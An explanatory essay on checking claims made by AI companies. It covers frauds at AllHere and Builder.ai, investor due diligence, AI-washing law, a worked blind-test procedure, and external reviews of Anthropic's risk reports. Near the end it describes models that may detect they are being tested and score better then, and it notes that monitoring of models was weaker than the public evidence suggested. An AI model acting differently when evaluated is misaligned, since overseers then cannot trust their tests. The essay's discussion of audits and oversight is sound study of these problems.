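The alleged lies at AllHere Education were mostly about money. Its chatbot for Los Angeles schools, Ed, launched in March 2024, and the company collapsed a few months later. That November, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft (*CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024).

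According to the indictment, Smith-Griffin told investors that AllHere had earned about $3.7 million in 2020, when it had earned about $11,000. She also allegedly named New York City's education department and Atlanta's public schools as customers, although neither had a contract. Testing the chatbot could not have checked either claim. Investors could have checked the New York contract by calling the education department, and the revenue by reading a year of bank statements.

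The investor would have needed to find the phone number independently. Prosecutors also allege that Smith-Griffin later set up an email account in the name of AllHere's real financial consultant and used it to send false figures to the largest investor. If a founder supplies both the documents and the person who confirms them, the investor has only one source.

### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

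Builder.ai, a London company that built apps for businesses, had backing from Microsoft and a valuation of about $1.5 billion. It told lenders that it expected sales of $220 million in 2024, but later cut the figure to about $50 million, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025). The Financial Times reported that the company also cut its 2023 sales figure from $180 million to roughly $45 million. Bloomberg's *‘Entrepreneur of the Year’ Brings First Big Bust to the AI Boom* (2025) reports that the founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, left as chief executive early in 2025 after investors began to suspect the numbers were inflated. Lenders seized most of the company's cash that May, and it went bankrupt.

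The lenders could have tested the 2024 forecast by comparing customers' payments in 2023 with the sales reported for that year. The reported figures come from unnamed people and provisional accounts. They are good evidence that the company overstated its sales, but they don't show who knew about the overstatement.

A claim then spread around the world that Builder.ai's AI assistant, Natasha, was really 700 engineers in India pretending to be a machine. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”* reports that the Financial Times traced the claim to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no record as a reporter. A newsletter writer repeated it to more than 500,000 followers on LinkedIn, and many news outlets copied it without adding any independent evidence.

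Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, also repeated the story, but he then spoke to former employees and published a correction a week later in *The Pulse #137* (Orosz, 2025). They told him that about 15 engineers had built a real code generator using language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and one of the generator's logs from April 2024 supports their account. The company also used between 500 and 1,000 outside developers to build customers' apps, which probably explains the number 700. Builder.ai was open about using them, and its 2021 marketing promised, in Natasha's voice, to build apps with "my network of geeks".

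The accusation also made little technical sense. People would have been far too slow unless they used a language model, and the company could have used one without them.

The former employees had a reason to defend their work, because the scandal threatened their careers. There was also some reason to believe the accusation, since the Wall Street Journal had reported in 2019 that the company, then called Engineer.ai, used people for much of the work it credited to AI. But the employees' account is much more likely to be right, because they gave specific details about the software, the team and the outside developers, while the post on X offered no comparable evidence.

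The false story hurt people who had nothing to do with the accounts. Customers confused Builder.ai with an unrelated company called Builder.io, according to The Express Tribune's *Builder.io faces PR challenge after Builder.ai human worker scandal* (2025). The article also repeated the claim about the 700 engineers as fact and said it had caused the bankruptcy. Reporters should check an accusation of fraud as carefully as they check the claim being disputed, and in this case a few calls to former staff were enough to do so.

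### How much investors check

Paul Gompers, Will Gornall, Steven Kaplan and Ilya Strebulaev surveyed 885 venture capitalists for *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2020). On average, a firm took 83 days to complete a deal, spent 118 hours on due diligence and called ten references. Those hours are about three weeks' work for one person, and they have to cover the founders, the market, the contracts and the accounts as well as the technology. The figures are investors' own estimates from before the AI boom, so they may not describe how investors behave now.

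Ten references can be enough to expose a fraud, but only if the investor chooses some of them, because a founder will pick people who have good things to say. The references also need to know the relevant facts. A former colleague may honestly praise a founder's energy without knowing that one of the company's claimed customers doesn't exist.

Investors often reply that they can afford to miss some frauds because a few large successes pay for many failures. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. If 19 fail completely and one returns 30 times the investment, the fund turns $100 million into $150 million. This is a good reason to accept the risk that a new technology won't work, but not to skip a phone call that costs almost nothing.

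Competition for deals helps explain why investors skip some checks. Suppose an extra check costs $10,000 and would expose 2% of the companies about to receive money as frauds. On a $5 million investment, it saves $100,000 on average. But if the founder has other offers, asking for the check may carry a 5% chance of losing the deal. The fund makes an average profit of $2.5 million per investment, so that risk costs it $125,000, which is more than the check saves even before the $10,000 fee. If every investor asked for the same check, founders could not avoid it by going elsewhere, and it would be well worth the fee.

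Investors check even less when they trust those who invested before them. If five investors each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a fraud, all five will miss it only about 3% of the time. If four trust the first, all five will miss it half the time, and the list of investors will look just as impressive. Former Builder.ai engineers told Orosz that they had seen no warning signs. One had trusted the company's leaders because the accounting firm Ernst & Young had named Duggal its entrepreneur of the year. An award like that shows what the judges believed, and they may have been relying on the judgment of famous investors.

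### The law on AI washing

Regulators call false or exaggerated statements about AI "AI washing", but US agencies mostly prosecute it under older laws. The main rules against securities fraud, which date from 1933 and 1934, forbid false statements and misleading omissions in the sale of shares if the information is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. They apply to a private start-up with three investors as well as to a listed company.

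A precise claim, such as "our AI completes 93% of purchases", is easier to prosecute because it is either true or false. A court may treat a vague claim, such as "our AI is revolutionary", as ordinary sales talk. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant meant to deceive, so an honest mistake about a model's ability is not a crime.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, instead requires a company to have reasonable evidence for a factual claim before making it, whether or not the company means to deceive anyone. A company can therefore break the rule even if its claim later turns out to be true. The FTC applied this rule to Workado's claim that its AI detector was 98% accurate.

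The FTC began a campaign called Operation AI Comply in September 2024 and started more than a dozen cases over AI washing in 2025, according to *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026). Many involved claims made to other businesses, which get the same protection as consumers. The FTC has also charged vendors that supplied misleading sales material for others to use. Fleischaker writes that enforcement had not softened by August 2026. The advertising industry's own review body, whose decisions have no legal force, was also criticising companies for advertising AI features before their release and for demonstrations that the products couldn't consistently match.

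The SEC brought its first AI washing cases in 2024, against investment advisers, and set up a unit for fraud involving new technology in February 2025. One of the clearest results so far concerns PGI Global, which claimed to trade cryptocurrency and foreign exchange with AI. Nisli reports that the trading platform did not exist. The company's founder, Ramil Palafox, raised about $198 million and paid earlier investors with new investors' money. He was sentenced to 20 years in prison in February 2026. Records obtained directly from an exchange would have shown that the company did almost no trading.

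These laws punish deception much better than they prevent it. Private companies that raise money from wealthy or professional investors generally have to file only a short notice with the SEC, which does not routinely review their sales material. Nisli points out that a fraud may go undetected for some time if no investor or whistleblower comes forward. The SEC inspects registered firms for false claims about AI, but those inspections don't cover most young start-ups. The absence of charges against a start-up is therefore weak evidence that it is honest.

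### Frauds that nobody catches

Court cases cover only frauds that somebody noticed, usually when the company ran out of money, an employee spoke out or a reporter took an interest. A profitable company with loyal staff and little publicity could keep up a similar fraud for much longer.

In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients had to find new auditors and faced unusually close scrutiny. The researchers compared the frauds that came to light at those companies with the frauds found at others. Their figure is for large American public companies, which must publish audited accounts. Private start-ups face fewer outside checks, so the share may well be lower for them, but nobody has a good estimate.

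Some false claims also become true before anyone checks. If a start-up used hidden workers in 2023 but had working software by 2025, its investors may have made money and its customers may have no complaint, so nobody would have much reason to look at the old invoices.

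## A checking procedure for investors, journalists and regulators

Nobody can run every check on every claim, so it makes sense to start with checks that take an hour and need no help from the company, and to run the checks that take weeks only on claims that pass the earlier ones. The table lists eight steps, roughly from least to most effort.

| Step | Who can do it | What it catches | What slips through | What ends the inquiry |
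|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the claim down so that it could fail | Anyone, in an hour | Vague wording, unfair comparisons | Precise lies | The company rejects every version that could fail |
| 2. Look for a broken theorem | A mathematician or computer scientist, in a day | Claims like Jan Sloot's | False claims that are possible in principle | A proved theorem forbids exactly what the company claims |
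| 3. Do the resource arithmetic | An engineer, in a day | Impossible speeds, hidden staff, prices below cost | False figures that agree with each other | The company's figures break a hardware limit and it can't correct them |
| 4. Ask for a checkable result | Anyone who can set a suitable problem | Systems that can't do the task at all | Hidden experts, rival models, unreported failures | The company can't produce a result that should be easy for it |
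| 5. Run a blind test on an isolated system | An investor, a large customer or a hired tester, in weeks | Hidden help, contamination, selected results | Weaknesses on tasks outside the test | The score falls below the agreed pass mark |
| 6. Confirm that the tested model is the one on offer | Any customer, if the tester saved some answers | Substituted models | Partial or very similar substitutes | The answers differ and the company can't explain why |
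| 7. Inspect logs and accounts | Investors before signing, regulators with legal powers | Hidden wages, invented customers, bills from rivals | Well-forged records | A bank or customer contradicts something important |
| 8. Follow up after release | Anyone | Worse service, higher prices, later substitutions | Faults that customers can't see | Nothing, because each new version needs checking |

The order of the checks can change. If the checks are independent and failing any of them ends the inquiry, you can minimize the average cost by dividing each check's cost by its chance of ending the inquiry, then working from the smallest result to the largest. Suppose calling a supposed customer costs $50 of somebody's time and exposes a lie 5% of the time, which works out to $1,000 per lie exposed. If the resource arithmetic costs $500 and ends the inquiry 20% of the time, the equivalent figure is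 $2,500, so the call should come first even though it belongs to step 7.

An inquiry can also end early by confirming the claim. If a company claims only to have a counterexample to a conjecture, a valid counterexample at step 4 is enough to prove the claim.

### Writing down a claim that could fail

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University guide for policymakers, reduces this step to three questions: what exactly is the company claiming, what did it test, and do the two match? The guide distinguishes a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from a construct, which they can't, such as intelligence. A claim about a construct needs much more evidence because somebody has to show that the test measures the construct.

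The guide lists five ways the match can fail. The test may leave out important cases, conflict with a trusted measure of the same ability, or measure something else, such as skill at multiple-choice questions. Its results may not hold in other settings, or people may do harm by acting on them.

The guide's main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. Experts with doctorates get about 65% of them right. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It only partly supports a claim about specialised science in general, because the test leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It gives very little support to a claim of general reasoning ability.

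The guide works well for inflated claims but is less useful against fabrication, because it mainly covers what a score would mean and not whether the company earned it. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a longer research paper by the same authors, sets out the same approach for AI researchers.

### A start-up that charges a hundredth of the price

Suppose a start-up called Tarn announces that it "matches the best models at a hundredth of the cost", and an investor is considering putting in $5 million. "Matches the best models" is too vague to test, so the investor and Tarn agree on a narrower claim: the version on sale today fixes faults in business software with a success rate no more than five percentage points below the leading model's. Tarn charges 2 cents per attempt, and the leading model costs $2.

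No theorem forbids this, because the claim covers ordinary faults, not every possible program. The price takes longer to check. The leading model uses about 200,000 tokens per attempt, at $10 per million. If Tarn's model uses as many, its price is 10 cents per million. Tarn rents H100 chips at $2 an hour, so each chip has to produce 20 million tokens an hour, or about 5,600 a second, to cover its rent. At 40% of peak speed, a chip running a model with 70 billion active parameters would produce about 2,800 a second, and Tarn would lose money on every customer. Tarn says its model has 10 billion active parameters. At that size, 5,600 tokens a second takes only about 11% of peak speed, which is feasible.

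The price is therefore possible, but it would be surprising for such a small model to be so good. Estimating errors could explain a fourfold mismatch between two new systems, but that is far less than a hundredfold saving. The investor asks Tarn to repair ten open faults in public programs, and it repairs eight. Anyone can confirm the repairs by running the programs, but Tarn's website could have used a rival's model to make them.

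The investor then pays for a blind test. Engineers at another company in the investor's portfolio take 400 old faults from their private records and prepare hidden checks for each repair. At half an hour per fault and $100 an hour, this costs $20,000, and running the leading model adds $800. Tarn passes if it fixes at most 20 fewer faults than the leading model. If the two models were equally good, Tarn would pass about 96% of the time. If Tarn were ten percentage points worse, it would pass about 5% of the time.

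Tarn brings its model on a computer with eight chips. The tester disconnects the computer from all networks, runs the model on the faults, and only then sends the same faults to Tarn's public service. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| Check | The claim fails | The claim survives |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model | 320 of 400 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Tarn on the isolated computer | 248 of 400 (62%) | 312 of 400 (78%) |
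| Tarn's public service | 316 of 400 (79%) | 314 of 400 (78.5%) |
| Tarn's monthly bill from the leading model's developer | $228,000 | none |

In the first case, Tarn misses the pass mark by a wide margin, so its claim fails. The 17-point gap between the isolated computer and the public service is also far too large to be luck. Tarn's accounts show that in the past month it sold 300,000 attempts for $6,000 and paid the leading model's developer $228,000. At $2 each, that paid for 114,000 attempts, or 38% of the total, which is exactly the share of faults that Tarn's own model can't fix. The gap arose because Tarn had been passing those faults to its rival. It used investors' money to pay the difference.

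Tarn can still make a weaker claim, that its real model saves customers money. A customer who tried that model first, and paid for the leading one only when Tarn's failed, would spend 2 cents plus 38% of $2, or 78 cents per fault, which is 61% less than using the leading model alone. That could be a decent business, but the investor should value it on that saving and think hard about whether to trust the people running it.

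In the second case Tarn passes. Renting the eight chips for the half hour they ran costs $8, or 2 cents per attempt, so the price covers the computing. If the investor gave the claim a 5% chance before the test, and false claims pass such a test one time in fifty, the chance is now about 72%. Clean accounts should raise it further.

Some doubts remain. With 400 faults, the true gap between the models could still be seven or eight points. The $2 is the rival's price, not its cost. If half of it is profit, the rival could halve its price, and Tarn's advantage would shrink to fiftyfold. The test covered only software faults, so it is weak evidence about legal work or medicine.

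The tester later compares the public service's answers with those from the test, to check that Tarn is still selling the model that passed. After six months, the investor repeats the test with 400 new faults. Suppose Tarn's model fixes 79% of them and the latest leading model fixes 88%. Tarn's original claim was true, but the company should stop making it.

### Investors: making payment depend on the test

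An investor can make part of the payment depend on the blind test. The contract with Tarn, for example, could pay $1 million at signing and put $4 million in escrow, held by a third party until Tarn passes. A company has a 96% chance of passing if its claim is true and a 2% chance if it is false. The second payment is therefore worth $3.84 million on average to a company with a true claim, but only $80,000 to one with a false claim. This gives companies that know their claims are false much less reason to sign.

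The first payment should cover the company's costs until the test, because a genuine start-up may run out of money while it waits. The investor should also decide in advance whether to allow a retest. One retest on new faults would let nearly all the genuine companies that failed by bad luck pass, but it would roughly double a false claim's chance of passing.

The contract should include the exact claim from step 1 and the founder's statement that it is true. If the claim turns out to be false, the investor has a simple case for breach of contract and doesn't have to argue about what "matches the best models" meant.

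Customers can do something similar by paying only for successful work. At a 78% success rate, Tarn could charge 2.6 cents for each repaired fault and nothing for failures, and earn the same amount. If its real success rate were 40%, Tarn would bear the loss.

Buyers should also read the licence before they sign. Ho and Martin describe a law school, with its own experts in AI governance, that agreed to use a company's AI product and found that the licence prohibited any "test or review" of it. A buyer should ask the company to remove such a clause, and be suspicious if it refuses.

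### Journalists: a few hours and no access

A reporter with three hours can still do the first three steps. The reporter can start by asking the company which version it tested, who chose the tasks, how many attempts the system got, what the cost includes, which outsiders have run the system, and who paid them. While waiting for answers, the reporter can do the arithmetic with an engineer and look up the founder's past claims.

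If the product is public, the reporter can also test it on twenty new tasks with clear right answers. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would get ten or fewer right in only about one in 400 such tests. A good result on so few tasks would be much weaker evidence, especially about cost.

A journalist can report a claim without endorsing it by attributing it to its source. The attribution belongs in the headline as well as the text, because many people read only the headline.

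| Company's wording | Better wording |
|---|---|
| Tarn matches the best AI at 1% of the cost | Tarn says its AI matches rivals at 1% of the cost, but no outsider has tested it |
| Tarn scored 79% in tests | Tarn reports a score of 79% on tasks it chose, and would not say how many attempts it made |
| Independent experts verified the results | A firm that Tarn paid got similar results, but could not examine the model |

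"The claim could not be independently verified" is often too vague. The reporter should say why, for example that the company refused a request for access or that nobody has tried to check the claim. If the company offers an early interview on condition that the reporter doesn't consult outside experts, the reporter should refuse or at least tell readers about the condition.

In 2022, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, published a list of eighteen common pitfalls in AI journalism. Several apply here, such as treating a company's spokespeople as neutral experts, repeating its publicity terms, playing down human labour, and printing performance figures without caveats. Another is presenting a system's limitations only as the opinion of "skeptics", which makes a known fault sound debatable. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* similarly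 advises readers to treat a company's benchmark score as a claim and check who produced it, whether anyone can reproduce it, and whether it is comparable with other scores.

A reporter who publishes an unverified claim should set a date to follow up on it. Three months later, the product will usually be either on sale or late, and both outcomes are worth reporting.

### Regulators: what the rules require

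The newest AI laws are mainly about safety, so they wouldn't make anybody test Tarn's claim about cost. Consumer and securities law covers that.

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. Benchmark results can also count towards the classification, as Salaudeen and colleagues point out, so a misread score could put a model in the wrong class. Developers of these models must evaluate them using up-to-date methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. The Act doesn't require an outsider to do this, but developers who sign a voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to use independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified.

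The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request access to the model, including its source code. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

American state laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model, but a developer can comply by reporting that none were. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less, which suggests that some very capable models may be exempt from these reports. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting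 serious incidents. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, discusses the weaknesses of both laws in an interview with Lawfare (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge is useful mainly because outsiders can see who hasn't kept it.

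In January 2026 Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits, as Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune. The Decoder reports that it had raised $7.5 million, including donations from employees of leading AI companies. Its main proposal is a scale for how much an auditor had to take on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four AI Assurance Levels:

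- AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly assesses particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all frontier developers.
- AAL-2 requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at how the company manages risk. They recommend it as the next goal for the most advanced developers.
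- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take still less for granted. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the result. Neither level is feasible yet.

The levels are for audits of safety and security, but the same idea would improve reports on other claims. Appen tested SubQ through a programming interface. Both this and an inspection of SubQ's weights would count as "independent testing", though the inspection would leave much less to be taken on trust. A regulator could require every outside report to state what the tester saw and had to assume.

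### Claims that nobody will answer questions about

Defence agencies often have to judge claims from countries that won't cooperate. In late 2022, for example, Chinese researchers claimed that today's quantum computers could in principle break widely used encryption. Some experts doubted the claim, but it still caused alarm. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, points out that checking such claims usually takes deep expertise, detailed information and a chance to run tests.

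DARPA's Scientific Feasibility programme, SciFy, is developing AI tools to do the early steps without that access. DARPA awarded the first three contracts for nearly $12.6 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Three groups seek to automate how to assess enabling technologies* (2024). A separate team led by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County received $3.8 million for a 32-month project, according to the university's announcement.

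The tools break a claim into parts they can check separately. Scientific American's *DARPA's AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims* gives the example of a country that says it has made self-repairing armour, which would have to stay solid in both jungle and tundra. If published research or a simulation shows that the material would melt on a tropical day, the claim is false. Another team's system uses several AI agents to gather evidence, ranks it and combines the agents' conclusions into one rating.

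In the first trial, the teams' tools had 48 hours to judge claims about materials, such as whether a certain additive would let lithium-ion batteries run at up to 10 volts. All the teams reached "moderate" agreement with human experts, which was DARPA's target. One researcher recalled that the experts changed their assessments 19% of the time after seeing the AI's analysis. By the spring of 2026, DARPA was evaluating a second trial, on claims about AI.

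These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. The tools may have agreed with experts who were wrong, and experts who changed their minds may not have improved their judgments. A stricter trial would give the tools only what was known in, say, 2023 and test whether they could predict which later results came true. Until such a trial is done, the tools look most useful for deciding which claims deserve an expert's time.

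### What confidential access changes

Outsiders who see a company's private evidence sometimes reach different conclusions from those who read only what it publishes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its models. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had access to internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with employees.

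Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

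The internal version had the most effect on the reviewers' view of Anthropic's monitoring, the systems that track what its models do. It included examples that the public version left out, which led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

The reviewers saw only the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. They say it redacted nothing and that their conclusions didn't change. That is reassuring about this review, but a right of veto means the public may never learn of an unfavourable one.

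Access has since become much deeper. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and they work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In November METR concluded that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR also found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, 2026).

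However, the public can check less of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR lists the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what kinds are missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

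A reviewer can also agree with a conclusion and reject the case for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A regulator who asked only whether METR agreed would have missed a serious problem with how Anthropic was judging risk.

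### Cost, secrecy, delay and gaming

The blind test of Tarn cost about $21,000, or 0.4% of the planned investment. A small firm that spends $10,000 a year on AI can't justify that, but it can split the cost with other customers or test 40 of its own tasks in an afternoon. Start-ups can fairly complain if twenty investors each demand a separate test. One test with a published method and saved answers would be better for both the start-ups and the investors.

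Most of the procedure doesn't require a company's trade secrets. A blind tester, for example, needs the system's answers but not its code. Companies are right that inspections can leak secrets, and the details of how Anthropic trains its models would clearly help a rival. Where auditors do need such details, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing them to only a few members of the team, on the company's premises. A company has a much weaker case for hiding the sort of simple figure that Theranos and Nate called a trade secret.

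Delay is a more serious problem. If a model is on sale for six months, a three-month test takes up half that time. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, that the findings expire when those conditions change, and that automatic checks run between full audits. A quick, narrow test of the current version is often more useful than a thorough test of the previous version.

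*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if governments won't act without strong evidence, they may never impose the reporting duties that would produce it. The argument is persuasive for light measures such as disclosure, but less so for banning a product, where a mistake does much more harm.

Finally, companies learn to pass tests. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers helped to expose this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Brundage calls the equivalent danger in AI the "Volkswagen problem". It can arise even if the company is honest, because a model may detect on its own that it is being tested. In its March review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) worried that this weakened the results. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*,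 adds that outsiders can hardly tell whether good scores on safety benchmarks reflect safe models or training to do well on those benchmarks.

Testers can send some tasks unannounced, from ordinary accounts and mixed in with normal work. If a system does much better on the announced tasks than on equally hard unannounced ones, testers should report the lower score and ask the company to explain the gap.
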